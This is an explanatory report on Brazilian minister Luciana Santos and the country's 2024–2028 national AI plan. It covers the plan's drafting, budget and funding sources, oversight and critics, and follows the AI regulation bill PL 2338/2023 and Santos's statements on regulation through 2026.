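# Luciana Santos and Brazil's 2024 national AI plan

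## From the 2021 strategy to the launch of July 2024

Luciana Santos has been Brazil's Minister of Science, Technology and Innovation since January 2023. Her ministry, the MCTI, coordinates the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan 2024–2028 (Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial, or PBIA), which the government unveiled on 30 July 2024 as "IA para o Bem de Todos" (AI for the Good of All). Planned investment is about R$23 billion. One of the plan's aims is AI sovereignty, by which the government means national control over the data, computers, models and skills that the country's AI depends on. Brazil had had a national AI strategy since 2021, but auditors had found that it lacked targets and deadlines, and Santos promised that the new plan would include them.

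### The minister and her ministry

Santos comes from Recife, the capital of the north-eastern state of Pernambuco, and studied electrical engineering at the state's federal university, where she entered politics through the student movement. According to the software-industry association ABES, she headed Pernambuco's weights and measures institute (1995–1996), then served as state deputy (1997–2000), mayor of Olinda for two terms (2001–2008), state secretary for science, technology and environment (2009–2010) and federal deputy (2011–2018). Congresso em Foco's *Primeira batalha de Luciana Santos* gives the same years from Olinda onwards.

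Santos was elected vice-governor of Pernambuco in 2018, the first woman elected to that office. She still held it on 22 December 2022, when president-elect Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's choice of her as minister became public. She was the first woman to head the ministry. She has also led the Communist Party of Brazil (PCdoB). Her official biography, which a senator read out at a May 2023 hearing transcribed in Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2023), lists her as the party's national president. The English version of an interview in Pesquisa FAPESP's *Luciana Santos* gives her party as the "Brazilian Communist Party", which is a different party.

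The ministry she took over was short of money. According to Brasil de Fato's *Ex-líder estudantil Luciana Santos será nova ministra da Ciência e Tecnologia* (2022), public support for research had lost R$83 billion between 2015 and 2021, and the science budget for 2022 was the smallest in ten years.

*Apresentação da Ministra da Ciência, Tecnologia e Inovação, Luciana Santos* (Santos, 2023) includes the organisation chart of the ministry she heads, which she showed senators that year. One of her secretariats, SETAD, is responsible for digital transformation and handles AI. Four outside bodies also answer to the ministry. They are Finep, which finances innovation, CNPq, which funds research and scholarships, the space agency, and the nuclear energy commission.

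Much of Brazil's AI policy is handled outside Santos's ministry. Congress has the bill for a general AI law, PL 2338/2023. Vice-President Geraldo Alckmin's ministry is responsible for industrial policy, and the Ministry of Management runs the government's online services and works on the national data infrastructure. Lula presides over the National Council of Science and Technology (CCT), the advisory body that drew up the PBIA, and Santos is its vice-president. Its other members are ministers and representatives of scientific societies, universities and business.

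### The strategy of 2021

Marcos Pontes, a former astronaut who was then science minister, issued the older document, the Estratégia Brasileira de Inteligência Artificial (EBIA), by ministerial order on 6 April 2021. That July he replaced its text through a second order, published in the official gazette (MCTI, 2021). The ministry's own edition, *Estratégia Brasileira de Inteligência Artificial* (MCTI, 2021), carries the name of its Secretariat for Entrepreneurship and Innovation.

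The work had started in 2019, when the ministry hired an AI consultant through a cooperation project with UNESCO. Officials then compared other Brazilian and foreign strategies and ran an online public consultation from December 2019 to March 2020 that drew about 1,000 contributions.

The strategy has nine axes. Three cut across all fields:

- legislation, regulation and ethical use
- AI governance
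- international aspects

The other six deal with particular areas:

- qualifications for a digital future
- workforce and training
- research, development, innovation and entrepreneurship
- use in the productive sectors
- use in government
- public safety

The 2021 strategy also sets six objectives, including "sustained investments" in AI research and the removal of barriers to innovation, but it gives no funding amount or date for any of them.

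Technology and business circles welcomed a formal strategy, but Nunes (2021) reported in *Estratégia Brasileira para IA é um passo importante* that it came three years late and already needed updating. Magrani (2021) was harsher, arguing in *Tendências nacionais e internacionais em Estratégias de Inteligência Artificial* that it left out whole dimensions of AI governance and put Brazil at a disadvantage internationally.

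The most precise criticism came from the federal audit court, the TCU, which examined the EBIA in 2021 as part of a wider survey of AI in government. The TCU's *Utilização de Inteligência Artificial na Administração Pública Federal* found that the strategy's objectives were not specific, measurable, achievable or time-bound. The ministry had set no baseline, indicators or targets for measuring progress, and the strategy did not formally establish the structures needed to manage it. TCU (2024) repeats these findings and adds that no rule defined how to monitor and evaluate the strategy.

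The EBIA did have a governance committee, whose secretariat wrote MCTI's *Relatório de Acompanhamento* (2022), a progress report on the strategy, and the ministry was responsible for monitoring. The auditors' complaint about responsible bodies was that the strategy itself did not formally establish these arrangements. Their list of faults does not include money, although that gap is plain from the objectives. A Senate evaluation later raised it for both the EBIA and the PBIA, having found no published set of budget codes that would let an outsider trace the spending.

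Work on the EBIA slowed when the government changed. The ministry told the TCU on 30 October 2023 that the monitoring report for 2022 was still unfinished, and it had published no work plan for 2023. Santos had been in office for ten months by then, so her ministry was partly responsible for the delay. Officials were planning a revision that might merge the two axes on skills and workforce, add cybersecurity and give more weight to public safety.

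### How the plan differs from the strategy

Two ministry presentations allow a direct comparison with the PBIA. *Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial* is by Valadares, a director at the ministry, and MCTI's *Plano Brasileiro de IA* covers the plan's management.

| | EBIA (2021) | PBIA (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | No sum attached to the objectives | About R$23 billion, with amounts for individual actions |
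| Named actions | Lists of "strategic actions" under nine axes | 85 actions: 54 structural and 31 for immediate impact |
| Deadlines | Objectives without time limits | Set for many actions, missing for some |
| Oversight | A governance committee without formal footing in the strategy | A working group under the MCTI, reporting yearly to the government's digital committee and to the CCT |

The typical entry in the plan lists a problem, a target, a sum and a source of money. One action is to offer at least 5,000 places on AI degree courses within three years. Another is to hold a yearly AI olympiad for schools, starting within twelve months, with the aim of raising the share of Brazilians who report a good understanding of AI to 85 per cent in two years. Other entries are much less specific. For R$152 million of doctoral scholarships abroad, the only target Valadares gives is the "specific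 targets of each initiative".

The Senate's science committee judged the plan more harshly. Its *Avaliação de Políticas Públicas* (Senado Federal, 2025) calls the PBIA an advance on the EBIA but holds that both still lack quantified targets, explicit time horizons and a baseline. The criticism about targets and time horizons is too sweeping for the PBIA, as the course places and the olympiad show. The point about the baseline is stronger, since the ministry's presentation gives no starting figure for the 85 per cent goal. The rapporteur was Marcos Pontes, now a senator, who was comparing his own strategy with his successor's plan.

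His evaluation also helps clarify whether the PBIA had replaced the EBIA, a legal question the launch left open. The committee treats them as parts of one policy, with the EBIA as the strategy and the PBIA as the execution, and it counts the EBIA among the norms on which that policy rests. The EBIA was therefore still in force in December 2025, although the PBIA had overtaken it in practice. The EBIA may even have the firmer legal form, because the committee's account of the legal basis mentions no act adopting the PBIA. As the EBIA is a ministerial order, Santos could presumably have replaced it with one of her own, as Pontes did with his first version, but she put it under review instead.

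### Lula's request and the council's draft

That review was already under way in March 2024, according to Correio Braziliense (2024). The push for a separate plan came from Lula. He had installed the CCT on 12 July 2023, and on 7 March 2024 it met at the presidential palace with AI as the main subject. The minutes, CCT's *Ata da 2ª Reunião Ordinária do Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia* (2024), give a fairly detailed account of the meeting.

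Santos opened the meeting by telling the council that Brazil ranked 13th in the world in scientific output but only 49th in innovation, so research was not turning into products and services. She said Brazil had 110 centres doing AI research, with four more to come, and that she wanted it to produce AI. Three invited academics spoke next. Virgílio Almeida, a computer scientist, argued that the country lacked regulation and a structure for strategic coordination. Roseli Fígaro spoke about the minerals the technology consumes and the largely invisible workers who label data for it, and Laura Schertel spoke about the risks of automated decisions.

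Lula then asked the council to define a concrete AI policy. He told the members that people were urging him to set up an AI working group attached to the presidency, but that he would give the CCT the chance to do the job. He also guaranteed the funding. In the minutes, his call for "concrete and feasible" proposals concerns regulation in particular. Jornal da Chapada quotes him more broadly, as wanting something feasible that Brazil could present to the world as a "genuinely Guarani" AI policy, a reference to one of the country's Indigenous peoples. In March, Santos said the council's plan would contain targets, objectives and deadlines. By April, Correio Braziliense reported, Lula was thinking of presenting the policy in his September speech to the United Nations General Assembly.

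The drafting took a little over four months. According to ministry figures presented by Valadares, it involved six workshops with 300 participants from 117 institutions, and more than 30 bilateral meetings with public and private bodies. Participants included council members, outside experts, companies, civil society groups, regulators and the government's own IT organisations. A working group drawn from ministries, industry and academia then consolidated the material. The number of written contributions is less certain. Valadares lists 22 documents from the CCT with 289 proposals, while slides from his own secretariat, SETAD (2024), list 38 documents with more than 300 proposals.

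On 23 July the council met again, this time at the ministry and with Santos in the chair. She presented the latest version, which had five axes and, according to CCT's *Ata da Reunião Ordinária do Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia* (2024), 62 structural actions, eight more than in the ministry's later presentation. Members mostly praised the draft. Emmanuel Tourinho, who spoke for the heads of the federal universities, admired how quickly so many participants had produced it. He also wanted the plan to take account of the people whose increasingly precarious work makes AI possible. The Foreign Ministry thought international cooperation was barely visible, especially with Latin America and the Caribbean. Jailson Bittencourt de Andrade of the Brazilian Academy of Sciences warned that centralised supercomputers would not be enough without an advanced computing network around them. The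 Planning Ministry asked for realistic actions and matching budget details.

Some of these comments seem to have had an effect. The draft called its short-term projects "pilot actions", which the Planning Ministry and the community universities' representative both disliked, and at the launch they were called "immediate impact" actions. The draft also proposed a superior council, an executive committee and thematic chambers to run the plan. Two members objected that the CCT already existed and could do much of this, and the working group that the government later set up is much simpler. The axis on "Regulation and Governance of AI" became one on support for the regulatory process, a more modest title that suits a plan whose drafters could not pass the law. A suggestion to rename the axis on business innovation, so as not to imply that only companies innovate, was not adopted.

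Santos closed the meeting by calling the proposal consistent and stressing sovereignty over the country's data. Members had until noon on 25 July to send further comments. On 29 July the full council received and approved the revised text, CCT's *IA para o Bem de Todos* (2024), which still had the word "proposal" on its cover.

Lula ordered the plan, chose who would write it and promised the money. The CCT drafted and approved it. Santos's own contribution is harder to identify. She led the July meeting and presented the draft, but the minutes of the March and July meetings don't record any particular measure as hers. Her ministry probably had more influence than this suggests, since the council's secretariat is in the MCTI and the head of SETAD offered to take charge of the members' contributions.

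### The launch

The launch took place at the fifth National Conference on Science, Technology and Innovation (CNCTI), the first in 14 years. Santos had invited senators to the conference for 4–6 June, according to Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024), but it did not open until 30 July, the day after the council's vote.

Lula received the plan at the opening session and spoke mainly about independence, data and jobs. Instead of waiting for AI from China, the United States, South Korea or Japan, he asked, "why not have our own?" (Benedito, *Brazil proposes $4 billion AI investment plan*, Reuters). According to MundoCoop, he wanted AI to create jobs and the country to train "millions and millions" of young people. He also complained that government agencies kept their data to themselves, and called for a structure that would bring it together and make it available to Brazilian society.

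Santos made the same point, saying that Brazil has a great deal of data, which the big technology companies covet, and that the government would integrate it in a way that did not yet exist, with its own "sovereign" cloud and in Brazilian language. Her remarks come from Serpro's *Governo mira a independência tecnológica com o Plano Nacional de Inteligência Artificial*. Serpro, a state IT company, had already built a government cloud, and its president used the occasion to recommend it, which may partly explain why the cloud is so prominent in this account.

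The legal status of the plan Lula received that day remained unclear. Jornal da Chapada had reported beforehand that he would sign a decree with the policy's guidelines, but neither Serpro nor Reuters reported a signature, and Reuters described the R$23 billion as a proposal.

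## What the plan contains and who pays for it

In July 2024, Lula received the CCT's proposal as a set of slides. The finished plan took almost another year. IIA-LNCC's *Final Version* (2025), a notice from the AI institute at the national scientific computing laboratory (LNCC), reported on 16 June 2025 that the plan had recently come out. Both versions put the total at R$23.03 billion for 2024 to 2028 and divide it among the five axes in the same way. The slides also give nearly every action a budget, a funding source and a target. In the final text, MCTI's *Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan* (2025), the actions have only a "challenge" and a list of "expected impacts", so anyone checking the ministry's promises one by one still has to use the 2024 proposal.

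### What the final version left out

The CCT wanted to spend R$1.8 billion upgrading Santos Dumont, the LNCC's supercomputer, so that within five years it would be among the five most powerful on the international TOP500 ranking. The final entry for the supercomputer keeps the goal, "Top 5 Worldwide", but omits the machine's name, the deadline and the sum. The ministry also says that every action has "specific and measurable objectives with defined deadlines", but the annexes don't include them. In a footnote, it promises to update the annexes regularly on its website.

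The government still had a sum for each of the 54 structural actions in April 2025, when it listed them in a table on gov.br. The final text left these sums out two months later, which made the plan harder to check. The omission also means that the complaint about missing targets, made in Senado Federal's *Plano de Trabalho* (2025), is largely correct for the final text, though not for the proposal.

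The CCT had also listed 18 actions that still had no funding source, ten for immediate impact and eight structural. None appears in the final annexes. They included retraining for workers affected by automation, a digital platform for public participation in AI policy, and a centre to monitor and promote sustainable practices in AI. MCTI still names employment and security among the nine areas of its immediate-impact work, although neither area has any projects left.

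### The immediate-impact projects

These projects apply existing AI tools to narrow problems, ideally with results within a year. They account for R$435.04 million, or 1.9 per cent of the plan. The best-funded health project, at R$60 million, is a system to speed up the diagnosis of strokes, breast cancer, tuberculosis and other conditions in the public health service. Its target was five pilot hospitals in the first year and twenty in the second. The agriculture ministry has R$85 million for a chatbot that gives weather and technical advice to 1.5 million farmers. The foreign ministry had R$200,000 and was to put a chatbot on the websites of 20 consulates by December 2024.

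The proposal had 31 such projects and the final version has 27. The four dropped projects all belonged to Caixa Econômica Federal, a state bank. They were a chatbot for staff, the coding assistant GitHub Copilot for the bank's developers, a tool to explain housing credit to employees, and software to help settle the remaining balances on housing loans. MCTI gives no reason for dropping them, though a bank's internal software did not fit well among projects meant to benefit the population directly.

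The ministry did not adjust the total. At the proposal's prices, the remaining 27 projects add up to about R$309 million, which is R$126 million less than the total. That difference matches the cost of the Caixa projects if their yearly sums are counted for three years.

Ten of the 27 projects were already under way with support from Finep, the innovation agency, and the final version labels them as ongoing. One of these is the largest project left on the list, a R$92.5 million loan to Take Blip for customer-service chatbots that the CCT described as already in commercial use. The loan is larger than the combined funding for the seven public health service projects (R$85.8 million).

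### The five axes

**Infrastructure and AI development** has R$5.79 billion for 13 actions. The largest after the supercomputer is Portuguese-language AI, at R$1.1 billion. This pays for curating Brazilian data sets and developing large language models (the kind of system behind chatbots) that specialise in Portuguese. The CCT's target was one "robust" model within 12 months. It also set a 12-month deadline and a budget of R$292.5 million for a complete national "software stack", meaning all the layers of software an AI application needs. In the final version, the stack is meant to work with existing free software, which is more realistic. Another R$765 million is for developing AI chips and supercomputer components with foreign partners. The chips were due in 24 months and two complete racks in 36.

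The plan allocates R$1.15 billion to eight **training** actions. Besides the degree places and the school olympiad, these include a R$250 million residency programme in companies, which the private sector funds under Brazil's information technology law. The programme aims to train 20,000 people a year until 2028, of whom 5,000 would learn to develop AI and 15,000 to use AI tools. It also aims to produce 50 designers of AI chips by 2028, a small number given the plan's hardware goals.

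The **public services** axis has R$1.76 billion for 19 actions. Of that, R$1 billion is for the "sovereign cloud", data storage that only public bodies or state companies would manage. The government aims to move its classified data there by 2027. In her foreword to the final version, Santos calls the cloud one of the plan's most emblematic projects. Other actions have small budgets for their goals. The Ministry of Management was to train 115,000 federal employees by 2026 for R$7.5 million, or about R$65 each, which is hardly enough for more than an introductory course. A system to predict extreme weather up to 12 months ahead was to be ready within a year, for R$15 million.

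**Business innovation** is by far the largest axis, with R$13.79 billion for nine actions. Its main item is R$9.1 billion for AI projects that serve the "missions" of Nova Indústria Brasil, the industrial policy launched in 2024. The target is at least 500 projects by 2028, or about R$18 million each. A further R$2.3 billion would support Brazilian data centres running on renewable energy, preferably in the North and Northeast, but the CCT left the targets for this item to the lenders. Another R$600 million would fund salary supplements to keep 1,000 AI specialists in the country.

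**Regulation and governance** has R$103.25 million for five actions, under 0.5 per cent of the plan. The largest is the National Center for Algorithmic Transparency and Trustworthy AI, at R$40 million. The CCT wanted it set up within 120 days and wanted it to publish a study on AI risks and algorithmic transparency six months later. Another R$51 million would fund two research networks, one to support AI governance at home and the other to help Brazil take part in international debates. The rest pays for an AI observatory that collects indicators and for guides to responsible use.

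### Where the R$23 billion comes from

The CCT's slides divide the total by source. The final version has no such breakdown.

| Source | R$ billion | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Credit (FNDCT/Finep, BNDES and others) | 12.72 | 55.2% |
| FNDCT grants | 5.57 | 24.2% |
| Ordinary federal budget | 2.90 | 12.6% |
| Private sector | 1.06 | 4.6% |
| State companies | 0.43 | 1.9% |
| Other | 0.36 | 1.6% |

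The FNDCT is the national fund for scientific and technological development, which makes both grants and loans, and BNDES is the national development bank. More than half of the plan, R$12.72 billion, is lending. Companies must apply for and repay these loans, so the figure is closer to a forecast of borrowing than to a spending commitment. Serpro described most of the R$23 billion as coming from the federal government, which is true only if public loans count. FNDCT grants and the ordinary budget come to R$8.47 billion, about 37 per cent of the total. Santos was more careful in her foreword, naming credit, public funds and private contributions as sources.

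For comparison, the CCT's slides put public investment in AI at R$14 billion in France up to 2030 and R$18 billion in the United Kingdom over ten years. Brazil's total is larger than either figure, but the part that comes from grants and the budget is smaller than both. The slides don't say whether the foreign figures include loans.

The R$9.1 billion for the industrial policy's missions is about 40 per cent of the whole plan. Together with the data centres, it makes up R$11.4 billion, or roughly 90 per cent of the plan's credit. According to the CCT's description, the action directs money towards AI from two of the industrial policy's programmes, Plano Mais Produção and Mais Inovação. Much of the plan's headline figure therefore comes from lending programmes that belong to another policy. Redirecting that lending may still change what companies invest in, but the R$9.1 billion may not all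 be new money.

Grants, by contrast, go mostly to infrastructure and research. The FNDCT grants in the gov.br table add up to R$5.78 billion, slightly more than in the proposal, and R$3.98 billion of that is for infrastructure and research, including R$1.8 billion for the supercomputer. In the proposal, the state oil company Petrobras and São Paulo's research foundation were to share the supercomputer's cost, but in the table as of April 2025 the FNDCT covers all of it. The Portuguese-language action has R$500 million in grants, so more than half of its R$1.1 billion depends on loans and private money. Most of the grants come under a new FNDCT programme for AI, and about R$785 million comes under older programmes for research infrastructure, talent and climate.

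The ordinary budget's R$2.90 billion is also uncertain because the CCT marked it as a projection, pending confirmation in each year's budget. The chart shows R$0.43 billion from state companies, although the proposal lists two of them, Serpro and Dataprev, as the source of R$1 billion for the sovereign cloud. The chart may count the cloud as ordinary budget spending, since federal bodies are the companies' customers, but the slides don't explain the discrepancy.

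In a ministry presentation in August 2025, Valadares gave planned investment as R$23.23 billion on one slide and R$23.03 billion on the slide about funding sources. The difference comes from the public services axis, which had risen from R$1.76 billion to R$1.96 billion. The ministry had reorganised that axis, cutting it from 19 actions to 13, and the gov.br table had already marked 17 of the 19 as under review in April. The slide on funding sources kept the old total, so it does not show who would pay the extra R$200 million. The presentation also still counted 54 structural actions, although those listed under its axes added up to 48, and it dated the larger total 2025–2029 instead of 2024–2028.

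### Who oversees the plan

The proposed superior council and executive committee would both have included representatives of business, universities and civil society. The government instead used a committee responsible for all digital policy.

Lula created that committee, CITDigital, by decree on 11 December 2024. Diário Oficial da União's *Decreto nº 12.308, de 11 de dezembro de 2024* (2024) establishes it to advise the president and brings together the heads of eight ministries and presidential offices. The president's chief of staff chairs it, and Santos is a member. It normally meets every six months. The decree does not mention AI and gives the committee no power over other ministries' budgets.

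A group that CITDigital set up in 2025 handles the routine work. Santos's ministry coordinates it, and its other 14 members are ministries, presidential offices and public or publicly supported funding bodies, according to Valadares. The group monitors the plan, proposes changes and draws up a yearly work plan. It must also report on progress once a year to CITDigital's executive committee and the CCT.

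The health, agriculture and environment ministries are not members, although the first two run the largest publicly funded immediate-impact projects. Business, universities and civil society have no seats either. They can follow the plan through the CCT, where some of them are represented, and the decree provides for an advisory council of outside experts. The proposal included a promise to publish regular reports on progress and impact. Valadares describes a narrower duty to report to two official bodies, and those reports need not be public.

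### Criticism of the design

The most detailed criticism is the Senate evaluation by Pontes, who issued the EBIA as minister. It assesses the EBIA and the PBIA together against nine criteria, rating eight as partly met and one, risk management, as insufficiently met. The evaluation drew on a hearing about the plan that Pontes also chaired, transcribed in Senado Federal's *27ª Reunião da Comissão de Ciência, Tecnologia, Inovação e Informática* (2025).

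The Senado Federal evaluation found no formal division of responsibilities and no clear accountability for the results. It warned that coordination without real powers tends to remain advisory. The decree supports this warning, because CITDigital can set priorities only by recommending them to the president. The evaluation also found no reference to periodic progress reports. That finding is too strong, since the working group has to report yearly, but the criticism about public accountability still holds.

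Another objection is that the government never documented why it chose these measures over others, which risks making the policy too broad. The final version describes Brazil's starting position in each axis but does not compare alternatives. According to the evaluation, it is also unclear who will pay to run and maintain the new infrastructure in the long term. This is a serious gap for a supercomputer, which needs electricity, staff and eventually replacement.

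According to the evaluation, the government held meetings and hearings, but outsiders have no stable way to influence the plan once it is running. The evaluation raises this concern especially for poor urban areas, traditional communities, people with disabilities and minorities. MCTI held workshops during the drafting and lists "participatory governance" among the plan's premises, but neither makes up for the lost seats on the oversight bodies or the participation platform that never received funding.

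The software industry responded more warmly. In *Brazil invests R$23 billion in four years to consolidate digital sovereignty*, published by the industry association ABES, de Borba described an ambitious agenda that combined innovation and sovereignty with commitments to ethics and social inclusion.

The environmental case for the plan rests on Brazil's renewable electricity. MCTI acknowledges that AI consumes energy and water, that discarded computers cause pollution, and that new data centres could overload the grid. Its main response is R$500 million for efficient, renewable-powered infrastructure at public research institutions, with a target of 42 projects. Neither version of the plan limits the new facilities' use of water or electricity. The centre that might have monitored them is one of the 18 actions dropped from the later version.

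Safety gets even less attention. The transparency centre is the only structural action devoted mainly to studying the risks of AI, and its R$40 million is less than 0.2 per cent of the plan. The Senate evaluation found that the policy recognises ethical and operational risks but has no method for managing them and no contingency plans for serious failures. Serpro's *IA em Ação promove debate sobre o Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial* reported remarks made in February 2025 by Eliana Azambuja, who coordinates digital transformation at the MCTI. She said that people often associate AI with fake news and job losses, so the drafters had looked for ways it could solve national problems. This explains why most of the actions are applications of AI, but it does not address the Senate's criticism, since a hospital using AI for diagnosis also needs a procedure for when the system fails.

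## Her statements on AI regulation and international governance, 2023 to 2026

The PBIA funds studies, guides and research networks under its regulation axis, but it does not bind anyone who builds or uses AI. Binding rules would have to come from Congress through PL 2338/2023. Santos has publicly backed an AI law since at least August 2024 but has said little about what it should contain. She has said even less about international governance, on which Lula and the foreign minister have been more outspoken.

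### What the bill would do

Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced the bill in 2023. It grades AI systems by risk, based mainly on what people use them for. Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024) gives the example of facial recognition, which may be low risk when it unlocks a phone and high risk when it is used for mass surveillance in public places.

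The Senate's version bans some uses, including social scoring by public authorities, autonomous weapons, and systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities to harm them. High-risk uses, in areas such as hiring, education, medical diagnosis and criminal justice, stay legal, but the companies and public bodies responsible must document how a system works, test it for errors and discrimination, keep it under human supervision and assess how it could affect people's rights.

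The data protection authority (ANPD) is at the centre of the SIA, the group of regulators that would enforce these rules. Regulators in fields such as health and telecommunications would keep their own powers. Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota tecnica Sistema nacional de governanca e regulacao de IA* (2025) asks how far the central authority's two roles would conflict. The authority would be a "residual regulator", handling uses of AI that no other agency covers, but it would also set general rules for the other agencies to follow.

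### From the Senate to the Chamber

The Senate took longer over the bill than its leaders had planned. The rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, read out a revised text on 4 July 2024, but five days later the special committee on AI postponed its vote. The committee approved a further revision on 5 December, and the full Senate passed it on 10 December. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023) records four senators against it: Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta. By then there were 244 numbered amendments. The Senate did not send the bill to the Chamber of Deputies until 17 March 2025.

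The Chamber chose to reopen the debate. Congresso em Foco's *Câmara quer nova abordagem para projeto de IA do Senado* (2025) reports that Luísa Canziani, who was to chair the Chamber's own special committee, promised a more technical discussion that would include developers and business. Aguinaldo Ribeiro became rapporteur.

The committee held 12 hearings between 20 May and 30 September 2025, the first on its own work plan. Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça (2025), in *Audiências Públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados*, counted the speakers at the other 11. Private companies and their associations made up 33.1 per cent of the speakers, government 27.7 per cent, civil society 21.6 per cent and the technical and scientific community 15 per cent. The shares varied a good deal by subject. At the hearing on national competitiveness, two-thirds of the speakers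 came from the private sector and none from civil society, while most speakers at the hearing on how to govern AI came from government.

When the hearings ended, speakers still disagreed about the main questions. One was whether the law should cover the general-purpose models underneath AI products or only the finished systems, which one speaker compared to choosing between regulating the engine and the car. The others were how to grade risks and whether to create a new regulator or strengthen the ANPD and the telecoms agency, Anatel.

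The executive then sent Congress a companion bill on the SIA. Under Brazil's constitution, only the president can propose bills that create or reorganise federal bodies, so a regulatory system designed by senators alone could have been challenged in court.

Many expected the Chamber to vote in June 2026, but on 9 June its president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week. Lins (2026) reports in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that Motta said Ribeiro had not finished his report, other measures were blocking the Chamber's agenda, and he wanted to talk to the Senate first. An agreement matters because the bill returns to the Senate if the deputies change it.

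By mid-July, Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Companies had no general AI law to follow, but they faced strict rules from the electoral court for the 2026 campaign. The Chamber was meanwhile advancing smaller bills. TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026) describes one that the science committee approved in June, which would give consumers the right to human review of automated decisions and require audits for algorithmic discrimination. The bill overlaps with PL 2338/2023, and passing both could create two sets of rules for the same systems.

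On 1 October the general AI bill, PL 2338/2023, was still in the Chamber with 37 other proposals attached to it, as Senado Notícias reported in *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). On 2 December Motta announced three weeks of intensive voting before the recess on 23 December, with the 2027 budget as a main priority, according to Grandi (2026) in *Motta anuncia esforço concentrado na Câmara para encerrar votações do ano*. That week the Chamber passed a different technology bill, which Vilanova (2026), in *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil*, describes as a competition law to stop large platforms from favouring their own products. That bill now goes to the Senate, while PL 2338/2023 was apparently still waiting for its vote. If the Chamber does not vote on it before the recess, the decision will probably fall to the deputies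 who take office on 1 February 2027.

### What Santos has said about regulation

Santos made her two most detailed statements on regulation in the summer of 2024, when the bill was still in the Senate. In a television interview on 2 August, three days after the plan's launch, she said the government firmly believed in the need for regulation because AI could threaten individuals, and that an ethical debate was unavoidable. Her examples were copyright, privacy and fake news made with increasingly sophisticated tools. Correio Braziliense (2024) printed the main passages of the interview the next day.

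She also said that her ministry supplied technical advice on the bill, while the government's political core coordinated its passage through Congress. She repeated the point about technical advice in the Senate a month later. The ministry's limited role helps explain why her public support for the law stayed so general, and it means she probably had little control over the delays that followed.

At a hearing of the Senate's science committee on 4 September 2024, transcribed by Senado Federal, Santos called regulation "fundamental", provided that it did not limit creativity and innovation. She described it as a way to defend Brazilian democracy and mentioned the use of AI in Argentina's elections. Answering questions from the public about fake news and child pornography, she said that people should not come to see such things as normal. She also said that the laws that apply in real life should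 apply online and that the large platforms should be held responsible.

Much of her argument was about social media. Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet company, was then in a dispute with Brazil's Supreme Court over an order to block the social network X, and Santos called it a matter of national sovereignty. She recalled that Brazilians used to complain that nine families decided everything they saw, heard and read. Now a handful of global companies did so, she said, and the world could not be left without rules and with "five global owners". PL 2338/2023 would deal with only part of this. The competition bill of December 2026 more directly addresses her complaint about concentrated power, though it regulates markets, not what people read.

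### The regulator, copyright and innovation

Santos made her clearest comment on the regulator when a member of the public asked whether Brazil would create an agency like Anvisa, which regulates medicines. She said the proposal had the presidency and a group of ministers at the top and did "not necessarily" include an agency. However, she described this arrangement as a way of monitoring and applying the AI plan. The question was about the law, so she seems to have confused oversight of the plan with oversight of companies. Her answer suggests that she saw no need for a new agency, but it does not show what she thought of giving the ANPD the central role.

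Santos criticized AI developers over copyright but did not propose a remedy. She told Correio Braziliense that many AI products circulate without naming their sources and that, although open data is good, developers often fail to respect authors' rights. The dispute in Congress is about payment and consent. Rodrigues and colleagues found speakers divided over whether developers should pay when they train a model on protected work or only when they use the work commercially. Another proposal was to let website owners opt out through a small file listing the pages that automated programs should not access. Santos took no position on these proposals in the interview or at the hearing.

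Civil society groups were more definite. Paula Guedes of Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital rights organisations, told Brasil de Fato that many digital artists were losing work to AI, which depends on human labour. She wanted the bill passed quickly because it guaranteed a minimum of safety, and she expected the Chamber to add to it. A researcher named Fernandes thought the safeguards only partly sufficient, telling Brasil de Fato that legislators had taken many uses off the high-risk list and turned some obligations into "good practices". This objection is serious because the strictest duties apply only to uses on the list.

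Industry worried more about the cost of the rules. On the afternoon of Santos's appearance in September 2024, the Senate's AI committee held a separate hearing on self-regulation, where speakers included the national industry confederation, CNI, and a technology trade association from Washington. But companies also want to know what the rules will be. FIEMG (2025), a study of the Senate text by the industry federation of Minas Gerais, advised businesses to follow the bill closely because some sectors depend on clear guidelines for using AI.

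At Santos's hearing, Senator Izalci Lucas argued against early regulation. He said that Brazilians still knew very little about AI, that lawyers were already drafting rules that could stifle it, and that health, justice and other fields already had plenty of laws that applied. Senator Teresa Leitão replied that precaution was different from prejudice. In her last campaign, someone had used AI to imitate her voice saying something she had not said. She went to court and lost, because the recording was not of her real voice and no rule covered the imitation. Her case is good evidence against Lucas's claim that existing laws were enough.

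Santos agreed with Leitão that Brazil needed a law and with Lucas that the law should not hold back innovation. She did not say which duties would be too heavy, which is what the two sides disagree about. Her comments came three months before the Senate settled its final text, so they cannot be taken as endorsing everything in it.

When asked at the hearing how the government would protect personal data in AI systems, Santos said that programmers and their algorithms would do it by identifying certain words. Her answer suggests that she sometimes sees protection as a technical matter. Such filters can help, but they do not determine who may collect the data or what people can do when someone misuses it.

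### The risks she names

Santos told the senators that AI was an opportunity but could also increase inequality, threaten democracy and leave some countries behind technologically. This last danger has most influenced her policies, including the sovereign cloud. She has also mentioned the water and electricity that data centres consume.

Her remarks about jobs are harder to reconcile. At the same hearing she said that AI would strongly affect employment and significantly change working relations, and that Lula wanted to leave no one behind. But she ended by saying that AI "will not replace people", because the data it uses comes from human work. That does not follow, since a system trained on human work can still do some of that work more cheaply. In both cases she proposed training the workers whose jobs will change soonest.

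Santos also wanted to make people less afraid of AI. She said the government had chosen the name "IA para o Bem de Todos" partly to overcome resistance to the technology, and she closed by urging people to master it for the public good. She described a medical system as gathering experience from many places and saving the doctor time, while the doctor still makes the decision. That fairly describes the diagnostic tools in the plan, but it fits less well with AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.

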